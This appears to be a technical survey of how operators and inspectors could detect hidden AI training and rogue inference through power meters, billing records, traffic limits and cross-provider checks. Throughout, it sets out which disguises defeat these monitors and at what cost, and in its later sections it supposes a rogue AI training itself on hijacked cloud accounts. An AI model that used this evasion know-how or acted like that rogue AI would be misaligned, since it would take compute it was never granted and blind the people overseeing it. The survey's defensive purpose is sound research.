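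The biggest practical obstacle is physical access. The H200 version in these studies is a card with its own power cable, so it is easy to fit a probe, although the probe misses any current the card draws through its slot. Many data-center GPUs sit directly on a circuit board, with no separate cable. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Covering every data-center AI chip could take millions of sensors.

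Inspectors would also have to protect the equipment, and Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, and searches for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The measurements could also expose the operator's models, because other researchers have used physical signals like these to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. One precaution is to keep the sensors off the internet and have inspectors read them on site under supervision.

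A cloud provider looking for a rogue AI in its own building can install probes without anyone's permission. It could start with the machines it already suspects and a changing random sample of the rest. Outside inspectors will probably have less access. Kimpson and colleagues expect the inspectors' meters to be at the supply to a rack or an entire building and to take about ten readings a second. At that rate, a 50-millisecond update could fall between two readings.

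## Detecting training from a building's power meter

A building's power meter is usually too slow to detect individual optimizer updates, but it can detect the rhythm of training iterations, which repeat about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for that rhythm and tested it on simulated data centers. One meter can cover thousands of GPUs without touching any of them. The method works best for finding a large training run in a building meant for inference.

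### Why a whole building pulses

Power draw rises and falls rhythmically during training because the GPUs pause their calculations to exchange gradients. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. The GPUs pause together, so their dips add up. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, calculate that the power draw of 100,000 H100s could swing by 67 megawatts. That is an upper limit, because GPUs draw more power when exchanging data than when idle.

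Estimates of the dip vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for a rack power supply, gives a dip of 80% for an H100. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training runs on a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which uses an average dip of 30%. This was a cautious choice because a shallower dip is harder to detect.

The power draw of inference servers also rises and falls, but each server usually responds to its own requests, so the fluctuations partly cancel. If 100 servers each vary independently by about 100 watts, their total varies by only about 1,000 watts (100 times the square root of 100). If they vary in step, the total varies by about 10,000 watts.

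A job on a single GPU has no other GPUs to wait for, so its power draw barely pulses. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the pulsing changed the GPU's power draw by only about 0.4%. An operator needs a probe on the GPU itself to find a job that small.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of training drifts in frequency, so the simplest way to find a rhythm, looking for one frequency at which the power varies unusually strongly, works poorly. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a frequency as it changes.

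The tracker first turns five minutes of meter readings into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power varied at each frequency over time. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and analyzes each frame separately. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz (cycle per second) apart, which gives the tracker 23 frequencies to search between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. These correspond to training iterations lasting roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds.

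It then builds a contrast map by comparing each frequency with the others in the same frame:

L(j, k) = ln( S(j, k) / M(j) )

S(j, k) is the strength of the variation in frame j at frequency k, and M(j) is the median strength across all 23 frequencies in that frame. A contrast of 0 is typical, and a contrast of 2.4 means the variation is about 11 times as strong as the median. Comparing with the median matters because the simulated inference varied more than training in this frequency range. Inference spread its variation over many frequencies, so its contrast was about ten times lower than training's.

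Finally, the tracker looks for the best path through the map, choosing one frequency in each frame. A path gains points for high contrast and loses points for changing frequency:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, k_j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

Here N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's frequency in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 Hz, and λ is the penalty for each step up or down, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. V is the highest total that any path can achieve, divided by N.

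The made-up contrast map below has four frames and four frequencies. Its rhythm speeds up by one step per frame.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 Hz | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **2.0** |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.0 | 0.4 | **2.6** | 0.2 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.1 | **2.2** | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.8750 Hz | **2.4** | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The bold cells on the path total 9.2 points. Subtracting 3 for the path's three steps leaves 6.2, so V = 6.2/4 = 1.55. The best path that stays at one frequency, 1.0000 Hz, scores only 0.80. Random noise also produces a few bright cells, but they are usually too far apart for a path to connect them without a large penalty.

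A full map has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The tracker avoids checking them all by keeping only the best path to each frequency in a new frame.

To set the alarm threshold, Kimpson and colleagues ran the tracker on simulated buildings in which inference was the main job. They chose about 0.91, the score that 1% of the windows from those buildings exceeded. A real operator would need recordings from its own building, made when it knew nobody was running a large training job.

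### Results without disguise

The tracker detected every undisguised run whose cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those whose cadence drifted the most. A test that looked for a single fixed frequency caught 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The search range may be too narrow for the largest runs. Choukse and colleagues report that power swings in production range from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size, and Chaudhary and colleagues put iterations at 1 to 10 seconds. An undisguised run with five-second iterations repeats at 0.2 Hz, below the tracker's range. It might still show up at 0.4 Hz, because power that drops and recovers abruptly also varies at multiples of its basic frequency. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model of a typical large run, the variation at twice the basic frequency is 81% as strong.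 Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. An operator could instead extend the search to lower frequencies, but that would require longer frames.

### What kind of meter it takes

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, every reading of a one-second cycle contains one complete cycle, so the readings hardly change. One-second averaging cut detection to 32% in the simulations, even with 20 readings a second. Taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

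Two readings a second are too few to correctly record a rhythm faster than 1 Hz. A 1.2 Hz rhythm shows up as 0.8 Hz, but the tracker can follow that just as well. Some meters filter out fast signals to prevent this effect, and those meters would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

An operator's existing equipment may not meet even these modest requirements. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs. Its power-management system averages readings over seven seconds, which would nearly erase a one-second rhythm in power draw. Choukse and colleagues want data centers to install much faster monitoring to catch oscillations that could damage the power grid. An operator could use the same readings to look for training.

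A meter closer to the servers can detect smaller jobs. In Meta's data center, each building draws about 30 megawatts, and panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts supply the racks. Based on Chaudhary and colleagues' figures for an H100, the power draw of a server with eight of them could swing by at most 4.8 kilowatts. That is about 2.4% of a full panel's load but less than 0.02% of the building's. Operators looking for a rogue AI's smaller training runs should therefore put meters on the panels or racks, although Kimpson and colleagues didn't test the tracker on such small jobs.

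### Eight classes of disguise

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the main training run, at 46 different strengths in all. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those strengths. The table shows the most each disguise hid.

| Disguise | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between iterations | 24% | 159% more time per token |
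| A cadence that drifts more than usual | 3% | 356% more time per token in one version |
| Varying the work in each iteration | 73% | No extra time per token, but 93% more compute to reach the same result |
| Shifting when iterations begin | None | Not measured |
| Moving the cadence within the search range | None | Not measured |
| Softening the rise and fall in power | None | Not measured |
| Filling in the dips | None | Measured only together with irregular pauses |
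| Mixing the run with other jobs | None | Not measured |

Varying the work was the only disguise that hid most windows. A second version of this disguise hid 55% of them and needed 267% more compute. The compute figure comes from tests on a very small model.

The tracker scores only the best path. A related method could recover some of the hidden windows by adding up the evidence from every possible path. On new simulated windows, it raised detection from 28% to 36% for the strongest version and from 45% to 61% for the other.

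The perfect score against mixing may overstate how well the tracker detects the main run. Kimpson and colleagues gave the power they took from that run to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and the tracker may have detected those jobs' rhythms instead. Filling in the dips could have a similar effect, because smoothing the main job's power use makes the smaller jobs easier to detect. In a separate test where unrelated work made up half the load, three more elaborate classifiers detected every run. That is better evidence, but only for jobs that use about half of the metered power.

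### Adding up evidence over a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce nearly three false alarms a day in each building where no training is taking place. The operator could reduce these by waiting for several suspicious windows, but would need a rule for how many are enough.

Kimpson and colleagues use a rule that works like a series of fair bets. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 windows from simulated buildings without a large training run:

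p = (1 + number of comparison windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

A small p means the score would be unusual in an innocent building. They convert it into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 has a multiplier of 5, and one that ranks above all 5,000 comparison windows has a multiplier of about 35. An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, has a multiplier of 0.71. The detector starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by each window's multiplier, and raises an alarm when the result passes 1,000. Starting from 1, five windows in a row with p = 0.01 are enough to trigger the alarm, since 5⁵ is 3,125.

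In a building without a large training run, the multipliers average 1, as in fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching $1,000, however long they play. Likewise, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, no matter how many windows the operator examines. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated days without a large training run and got three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

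They then simulated 200 day-long training runs for each of the two versions of the work-varying disguise.

| Time observed | Runs caught: version that hid 55% of windows | Runs caught: version that hid 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | Not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching longer probably wouldn't catch the remaining 13%. Their cadences happened to suit the disguise, and the tracker flagged some of them in no more than 2% of windows, close to the 1% expected in a building with no hidden training. For nearly all of these runs, the running total doesn't grow on average, so this rule would never catch them.

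A detector left on permanently also becomes slower to catch training that starts later. The simulations don't show this delay because every run was already training when observation began. The running total tends to shrink by about 18% in each ordinary window, so after one day without training it is around 10⁻²⁴. Even a blatant training run, which multiplies the total by 35 in every window, would then take an hour and a half to trigger an alarm instead of ten minutes, and a disguised run would take much longer. Restarting the total every day limits the delay, but each restart brings a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm every three years per building.

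The guarantee also depends on false alarms being unrelated to each other. If a non-training job with a steady rhythm runs all night, it can produce dozens of high scores in a row and push the total past 1,000.

### Other jobs with a rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five harmless loads with a regular rhythm. One did all the work of training but discarded the updates, and another calculated gradients without using them. The others were a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. The three elaborate classifiers flagged all five as training at least 97% of the time.

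A better classifier could not fix this, because two jobs that draw power in exactly the same pattern produce identical readings on any meter. Some real inference may also have such a pattern. Large batches of offline work, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, can repeat the same steps in near unison, as can a group of servers that only process prompts.

GPUs can add a rhythm of their own to the power draw. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever its load varied. In a large cluster, these rhythms should partly cancel because the cards aren't synchronized. Operators could keep a list of known harmless rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known noise. But an evader who obtained the list could change the training run's rhythm to match one of them.

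In a building where tenants are allowed to train models, the tracker will constantly detect permitted training. It is also hard to tell from the meter how large each run is, because total power sets only a loose limit on how much computation took place, as Kimpson and colleagues found in a separate study of energy use. An operator could compare the rhythm the tracker detects with the iteration times in the logs of authorized runs. A strong rhythm that matches none of them would be worth investigating, though nobody has tested how well this works when many runs overlap.

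Asynchronous training, in which GPUs don't all wait for each other before continuing, poses the opposite problem because it may have no clear rhythm to detect. Choukse and colleagues note that it avoids the power swings but can make the model learn more slowly or less accurately. They still encourage developers to explore it for the sake of the grid, so it may become more common among developers who aren't hiding anything.

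Kimpson and colleagues designed the tracker only for synchronized training, but they also tested their three classifiers on a simulated run with a loose, drifting rhythm. The classifiers detected it 47%, 59% and 100% of the time. A run spread over several sites is also harder to find because each meter measures only part of its power use.

### When data centers smooth their own power

Swings in a data center's power use can grow into much larger oscillations if they match a natural frequency of the grid. In 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation issued its highest level of alert about data centers. It is also taking steps toward mandatory rules, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites connection requirements that would limit how strongly a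 data center's load can oscillate.

Some racks already include energy storage to smooth out such swings. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. When NVIDIA trained a language model on a rack with these power supplies, the supplies largely eliminated variations in the rack's power draw from the grid and cut its peak by 30%. NVIDIA is also bringing the supplies to its GB200 racks. Santiago Grijalva, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the technology was a moderately big deal but limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

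Other hardware can also smooth the power draw. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a rack-level unit that can handle 10 kilowatts and costs $3,500 in parts (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, 2026). At that price, the parts for enough units to smooth 100,000 H100s, which draw up to 70 megawatts, would cost about $25 million, which wouldn't deter anyone who could afford the GPUs.

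How much a given store can hide depends on the cadence. To flatten a load that switches between two power levels, it needs to hold at least

energy = P × d × (1 − d) × T

where P is the size of the swing, d is the share of each iteration spent at high power, and T is the length of the iteration. For example, if a 1,200-watt GPU dips by 30% and spends 70% of each one-second iteration calculating, the store needs 360 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1, or about 76 joules. NVIDIA's 65 joules would nearly flatten that load. Ten-second iterations would need ten times as much energy, so most of their rhythm would get through. This is another reason to search for slower cadences than Kimpson and colleagues did.

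Partial smoothing may not defeat the tracker. In the simulations, removing half of the signal around the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the search range lowered the rate to between 45% and 63%. Storage that flattens the load completely would remove the signal the tracker relies on.

### Where a second meter would go

A second meter between the energy storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, can still detect the training rhythm. If the storage is a large battery for the whole building, both meter locations are outside the racks.

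In NVIDIA's racks, the capacitors are inside the power supplies, which convert the building's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC) for the GPUs. A meter on the AC side would measure only the smoothed load, so the second meter has to go on the DC side, inside the rack. NVIDIA measured both sides during its test and still found the usual spikes in the DC output.

Metering inside the racks takes much more equipment than a single meter at the building's supply. A data center with 83,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would have about 1,150 racks to meter. An operator could start with the racks that run its least trusted jobs. An outside inspector would need far more access than for the building meter.

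A second meter doesn't help when the GPUs smooth their own power by doing dummy calculations during the dips. Meta uses software that does this, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the pulses from training while slowing the job by less than 3%. This is another reason to doubt the tracker's perfect score against filled-in dips. NVIDIA's GB200 has a similar feature in hardware, but Choukse and colleagues found that it still allows a GPU's power to vary by at least 20% of its rated maximum.

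An operator that runs the power smoothing itself can turn it off on a few racks for several minutes and see whether the power draw starts to rise and fall in a regular pattern. If a tenant is filling in the dips, the operator can't turn the smoothing off and would have to look for the optimizer updates with a probe on the GPU.

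## Finding work split across accounts, providers and sites

A power meter measures only the equipment connected to it, and a provider's billing records cover only its own customers. Someone who divides a large job among several accounts, companies or buildings can make every part look small, even if all the meter readings and billing records are accurate.

Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" to mean splitting or altering a computing job so that it escapes rules meant for large ones. It resembles the banking crime of structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid attention sometimes divide a large deposit into smaller ones.

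In sequential splitting, one account trains a model and saves the weights, and another account continues from them. In parallel splitting, several accounts train copies of the model simultaneously and periodically combine their results. Seferis and Fist consider sequential splitting the most straightforward and economical, because the training barely changes. An evader can also disguise the parts, for instance as weather simulations, so that nobody thinks to add them up.

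### Adding up a customer's computing

Heim and colleagues calculate a customer's compute budget by multiplying the number of chips rented by their peak speed, the rental time and the utilization, which here means the share of peak speed the job achieves. The same calculation shows how many chips a large training run needs.

An H100 at full speed can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.7 × 10²¹ in 90 days. At that rate, about 13,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, in 90 days. Real training runs are much slower. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting data-center traffic, cites a utilization of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3 405B. At 40%, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s.

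A provider that set its cutoff at 60,000 H100s would be assuming a utilization of only 22%, and would miss customers who could finish the run in time with little more than half that many chips. Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, could halve that requirement to about 16,000.

The table shows what each provider would see if a developer divided this run equally among ten of them.

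| | One provider | Ten providers in sequence | Ten providers in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at each provider | 32,500 | 32,500 | 3,250 |
| Time at each provider | 90 days | 9 days | 90 days |
| Operations at each provider | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

Each of the ten could calculate its own share correctly and still have no evidence that anyone had crossed the threshold, unless it knew that the customers were the same or that the jobs were connected.

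### Putting the parts back together

Seferis and Fist propose a two-stage procedure for finding split work. In the first stage, the provider labels each job as training, potentially training or non-training. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that label. Otherwise, it compares the job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers with a threshold for each. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potentially training.

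In the second stage, the provider collects all of one customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up those that ran one after another and flags the customer if either the total or the average speed is too high. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. Finally, it combines the two kinds of sum to catch a run split both ways.

The threshold for the combined total comes from the law, for example 10²⁶ operations. To make a run of that size take at least three years, the speed threshold would have to be about 10¹⁸ operations a second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. Any customer running a faster job would face an inspection, even if it was only serving a chatbot or simulating the weather. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few companies to rent hardware on that scale and consider a missed training run much worse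 than an unnecessary inspection.

The procedure assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them record the necessary measurements. It also assumes that these providers verify their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator, possibly using anonymous customer numbers. Seferis and Fist did not test the procedure on real or simulated records, so there is no measured detection rate.

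Identity checks and shared records are the assumptions furthest from current practice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require identity checks like those at banks. The Commerce Department later proposed a rule that, according to Lawfare, would require providers to identify both the account holder and the account's ultimate owner. The proposal also covers resellers, which buy cloud computing and sell it on. A provider that knows only the reseller can't tell whether ten jobs belong to ten customers or to one.

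National rules also leave gaps between countries. Customers can rent computing power from anywhere in the world, and Chinese companies can legally lease it from clouds in the United States or in third countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Providers in different countries would need to share records to recognize a run split between them. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* suggests a less demanding measure, in which the US government would regularly collect the total computing that providers rent to each region. An unexplained rise in small jobs could be an early sign of structuring, but regional totals wouldn't show which accounts were responsible.

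Even with perfect records, the procedure can miss work split into small jobs. Jobs that fall below all three first-stage thresholds never reach the second stage, so nobody adds them up. A 90-day job on one server with eight H100s stays far below the first-stage threshold of 10²⁴ operations and produces no traffic between servers. About 4,000 such jobs would add up to 10²⁶ operations, and none would count as potential training.

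Until recently, nobody could have trained one large model that way, because the servers would have needed a very fast network between them. Seferis and Fist say their method fails if the parts of a run can be small and exchange almost no data, because the provider then has no way to connect them.

### Training with little communication

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of a model independently for many steps, then sends the other sites only the overall change in its weights. The sites average these changes, update their copies and start again. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. If the sites exchange weight changes once every H steps, rather than gradients after every step, and compress them by a factor of c, average traffic falls by a factor of H × c.

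The model learns less efficiently as a result, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill. Two copies may descend into neighboring valleys, and their average may lie on the hill between them.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut data exchange by a factor of up to 500. It describes INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, on GPUs on different continents. The sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. The first models of this kind did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though their developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

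Covenant-72B, from 2026, is about seven times as large. According to Rahman, it matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B after training on much less text. Its developers compressed the exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the hardware spent 94.5% of its time computing instead of waiting for data. Google researchers have since published a version of DiLoCo that can combine different types of chips and keep running when some of them fail.

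These results weaken Seferis and Fist's case for doubting that low-communication training would work at the frontier, which rested on the experiments they knew of involving at most a billion weights and four servers. They also expected that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a frontier run with conspicuous, regular exchanges. Kryś and colleagues are less sure the exchanges would be regular, since a developer can vary the time between them. Still, Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶, so nobody has publicly shown that the method works for the largest runs.

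Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, and decentralized training, in which volunteers contribute hardware and no one is in charge. Large companies already use distributed training. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. A company training this way could still stop the run. In a fully decentralized network, the machines would coordinate among themselves and replace any that dropped out, so there might be no obvious place to shut a model down. No network was fully decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but several startups were trying to build one.

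### Sites too small to notice

Anyone who owns chips can avoid cloud providers and spread the hardware across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how this could undermine MIRI's proposed international agreement, which would require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. A frontier data center shows up in satellite images and on the power grid, but Rahman concludes that sites below the registration threshold would escape both thermal and electrical detection.

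Rahman modeled how much training such sites could do together over ordinary internet connections in up to two years. The table shows the cheapest way to reach each of three thresholds. The last column gives the size of a well-planned run in a single data center that would produce an equally good model.

| Threshold | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
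| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's proposed limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ operations (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The largest run would cross the California threshold but produce a model no better than one from a conventional run a fifth of that size. This is mainly because each site has too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a small one for far longer than is efficient. The network is also a severe bottleneck at this scale. In one data center, the same 75,000 or so chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than six weeks at 40% utilization.

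The smaller runs are a much more serious problem. Many companies and criminal groups could afford a $1.6 million run across two sites, and the small efficiency loss would do little to deter them. The estimates for smaller runs are also more reliable, because Rahman based the efficiency losses on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies. The two-site estimate therefore needs far less extrapolation than the one for 4,706 sites.

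Rahman writes that the evader would still exceed the thresholds by a wide margin in six months. The table's configurations don't support this, because the cheapest ones only just reach their targets in two years. Finishing in six months would take about four times as many chips, and probably more, since efficiency usually falls as the number of sites grows. That would help investigators, who could look for larger purchases and more staff.

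Rahman also rated six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
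| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Monitoring internet traffic gets a poor rating as a way to find split workloads because each site would need less than 40 megabits a second of bandwidth, which is below the average speed of an American home connection. Most traffic is also encrypted, and an evader could vary its timing or send it through other servers.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed answer to a challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a millisecond of the challenge being sent proves the chip is less than 150 kilometers from the server. Existing chips don't have this feature, and many could never get it through an update.

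MIRI's agreement defines clusters only by speed, so a site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed can hold a much larger model without having to register. Rahman recommends closing this loophole by also registering any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50% more.

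More sites also mean more people who could report the operation, because someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. An inspector who finds one site may also find evidence of the others. But training with the newest methods can continue after individual sites are lost, so Rahman advises coordinating inspections of all the suspected sites.

### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

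Inside a data center, the operator can impose the limits on network capacity that Scher and Thiergart proposed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype of such limits under the supervision of Aaron Scher at MIRI. They measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100s.

Training language models across both servers produced an average of 2 to 3 GB of traffic a second. Text generation produced about 10 KB a second, and image generation reached 700 KB a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore suggest a limit of 1 MB a second. They also set an alarm for any server that sends more than 2 GB in an hour, because their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts. That alarm may need adjusting for image services, since a server that kept up 700 KB a second would send 2.5 GB in an hour.

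The ordinary training run sent more than 10 TB in about an hour and a half. With DiLoCo, which was set to exchange data every 500 training steps, total traffic fell to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, far above anything from inference. A hard limit of 1 MB a second would have stretched the exchanges to 28 hours in total.

Compression could defeat the limit, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. They estimate that training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, requires each copy to exchange about 270 GB a second. A group of 72 GPUs running inference on the same model needs about 1.4 MB a second, almost 200,000 times less. But if the copies exchanged data 500 times less often and compressed it as much as Covenant-72B did, training would need about 3.7 MB a second. That is less than three times the figure for inference,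 so a limit that leaves legitimate users a comfortable margin might also allow the training. Nobody has shown that a model this large would still learn well with data exchanged so rarely and compressed so much.

Under a limit of 1 MB a second, loading 140 GB of model weights onto a server would take 39 hours. The operator therefore has to allow exceptions for loading models, though it can restrict them to incoming data. The prototype's monitor ran on the suspect's own servers, where the suspect could easily falsify its readings. A cloud provider can avoid this by enforcing the limit on its own switches.

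The limits also don't affect training that fits inside one group of chips. Adapter training across several groups may stay within the limits too, because the groups exchange updates for only a small share of the weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, consists mostly of inference and may need little traffic between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both cases for future work.

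Lucid Computing proposes combining a traffic limit with two other restrictions. Each group of chips would have only enough memory to run current models, and a router would send every incoming request to a random group. Random routing would make it very slow to train a model whose layers are spread over several groups, because a group could not choose where its results went. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much computing as usual. An AI model produced that estimate. When Lucid Computing published the design, nobody had built it or tried to get around it. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the design gives weaker protection against training smaller models.

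### Splitting with stolen identities

Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* describes how human attackers can already take over AI models in compromised cloud accounts and use the victims' computing power. Any search that starts by adding up each customer's jobs would miss a rogue AI doing this on a larger scale, because each hijacked account would belong to a different, real customer.

If an AI controlled a thousand such accounts and ran one eight-H100 server on each for a week at 40% utilization, it could perform 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the total for Covenant-72B. Each account would perform about 1/500 of the amount that Seferis and Fist treat as potential training. Sharing records between providers wouldn't help, because the accounts would appear to belong to a thousand unrelated customers.

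The chip registry and location checks wouldn't help either, because the chips would be where their owner had registered them, in a data center inspectors already knew about. These measures would help only if the AI acquired its own hardware, probably with help from people who could later report it.

Connections between the accounts would still reveal an AI that was training one model across all of them. Seferis and Fist's procedure first groups jobs by customer and then checks whether they exchange data. A provider could instead start by looking for GPU servers that regularly exchange data even though they belong to different customers. It could do this using its own network records, without knowing the customers' real identities. Kryś and colleagues likewise suggest monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with which addresses, but they expect this to be difficult across several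 providers unless the providers share information.

Rahman's low rating for traffic monitoring may not apply to cloud providers. An internet provider would have to pick out a few sites among millions of homes, while a cloud provider knows which of its machines have GPUs and can ignore the rest. If the AI sent all its traffic through a relay, the cloud provider could look for many accounts that exchange similar amounts of data with the same outside address. Some innocent accounts would match, since many customers use the same storage services. Nobody has tested how many false alarms this would cause.

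Sequential splitting leaves less evidence, because the accounts don't need to communicate while they work. But each account has to pass the partly trained model to the next. For a model with 70 billion weights, that transfer is at least 140 GB, and usually several times more, because training also needs the optimizer's running averages. A provider could look for a large upload at the end of one job that matches a download at the start of another.

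Classifiers that examine one job at a time can still recognize each part of a split run as training, whichever account it runs under. The provider could then compare the result with the account's history and investigate customers who start training models for the first time.

Using more stolen accounts also makes it more likely that a victim will notice. If each account holder has a 2% chance of spotting the intrusion on a given day, a single stolen account will probably last for weeks. With a hundred accounts, the chance that nobody notices on the first day is 13%, assuming the victims act independently. One complaint might then lead the provider to the other accounts, if it has kept records of which machines the stolen account communicated with.

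Network limits don't depend on identity, so stolen accounts don't weaken them. An operator can apply them strictly in a cluster that only runs inference, including a developer's own. A general cloud provider can't, because many of its customers pay for fast networks to train models. But it could restrict traffic between different customers' GPU servers and make exceptions on request, since few customers have reason to train a model together. This would slow training across stolen accounts but wouldn't affect separate copies of an AI that only run inference.

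## Finding unauthorized inference among permitted inference

A rogue AI can keep running, plan, write code and send messages using inference alone. Most of the detectors in the earlier sections detect only signs of training. The power-meter detector that Kimpson and colleagues built, for example, would give a normal score to a building full of rogue inference.

A detector for inference wouldn't solve the problem either. If a cloud runs 10,000 permitted inference jobs and one rogue one, a perfect detector would flag all 10,001. The rogue job may look no different at the hardware level, because a rogue AI can use the same model, serving software and GPUs as a paying customer. The job could then also pass a signature check like Kimpson's.

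### How much hardware one copy needs

Running a model mainly requires memory, because its weights have to fit on the GPUs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that leading models now often have hundreds of billions of weights. One is Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and that Alibaba researchers used to produce training data (*Let It Flow*, 2025). It has 480 billion weights but uses only about 35 billion for any one token. This reduces computation but not memory, since the next token may need different weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses a larger example, a 1 TB model, which would have a trillion weights at 1 byte each.

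The number of GPUs has to be at least

(weights × bytes per weight + key-value cache) / memory per GPU

The table gives the minimum for the weights alone. Storing each weight in fewer bytes makes the model smaller but can make its answers slightly worse.

| Model | Bytes per weight | Size of weights | H100s (80 GB each) | B200s (192 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 billion weights | 2 | 960 GB | 12 | 5 |
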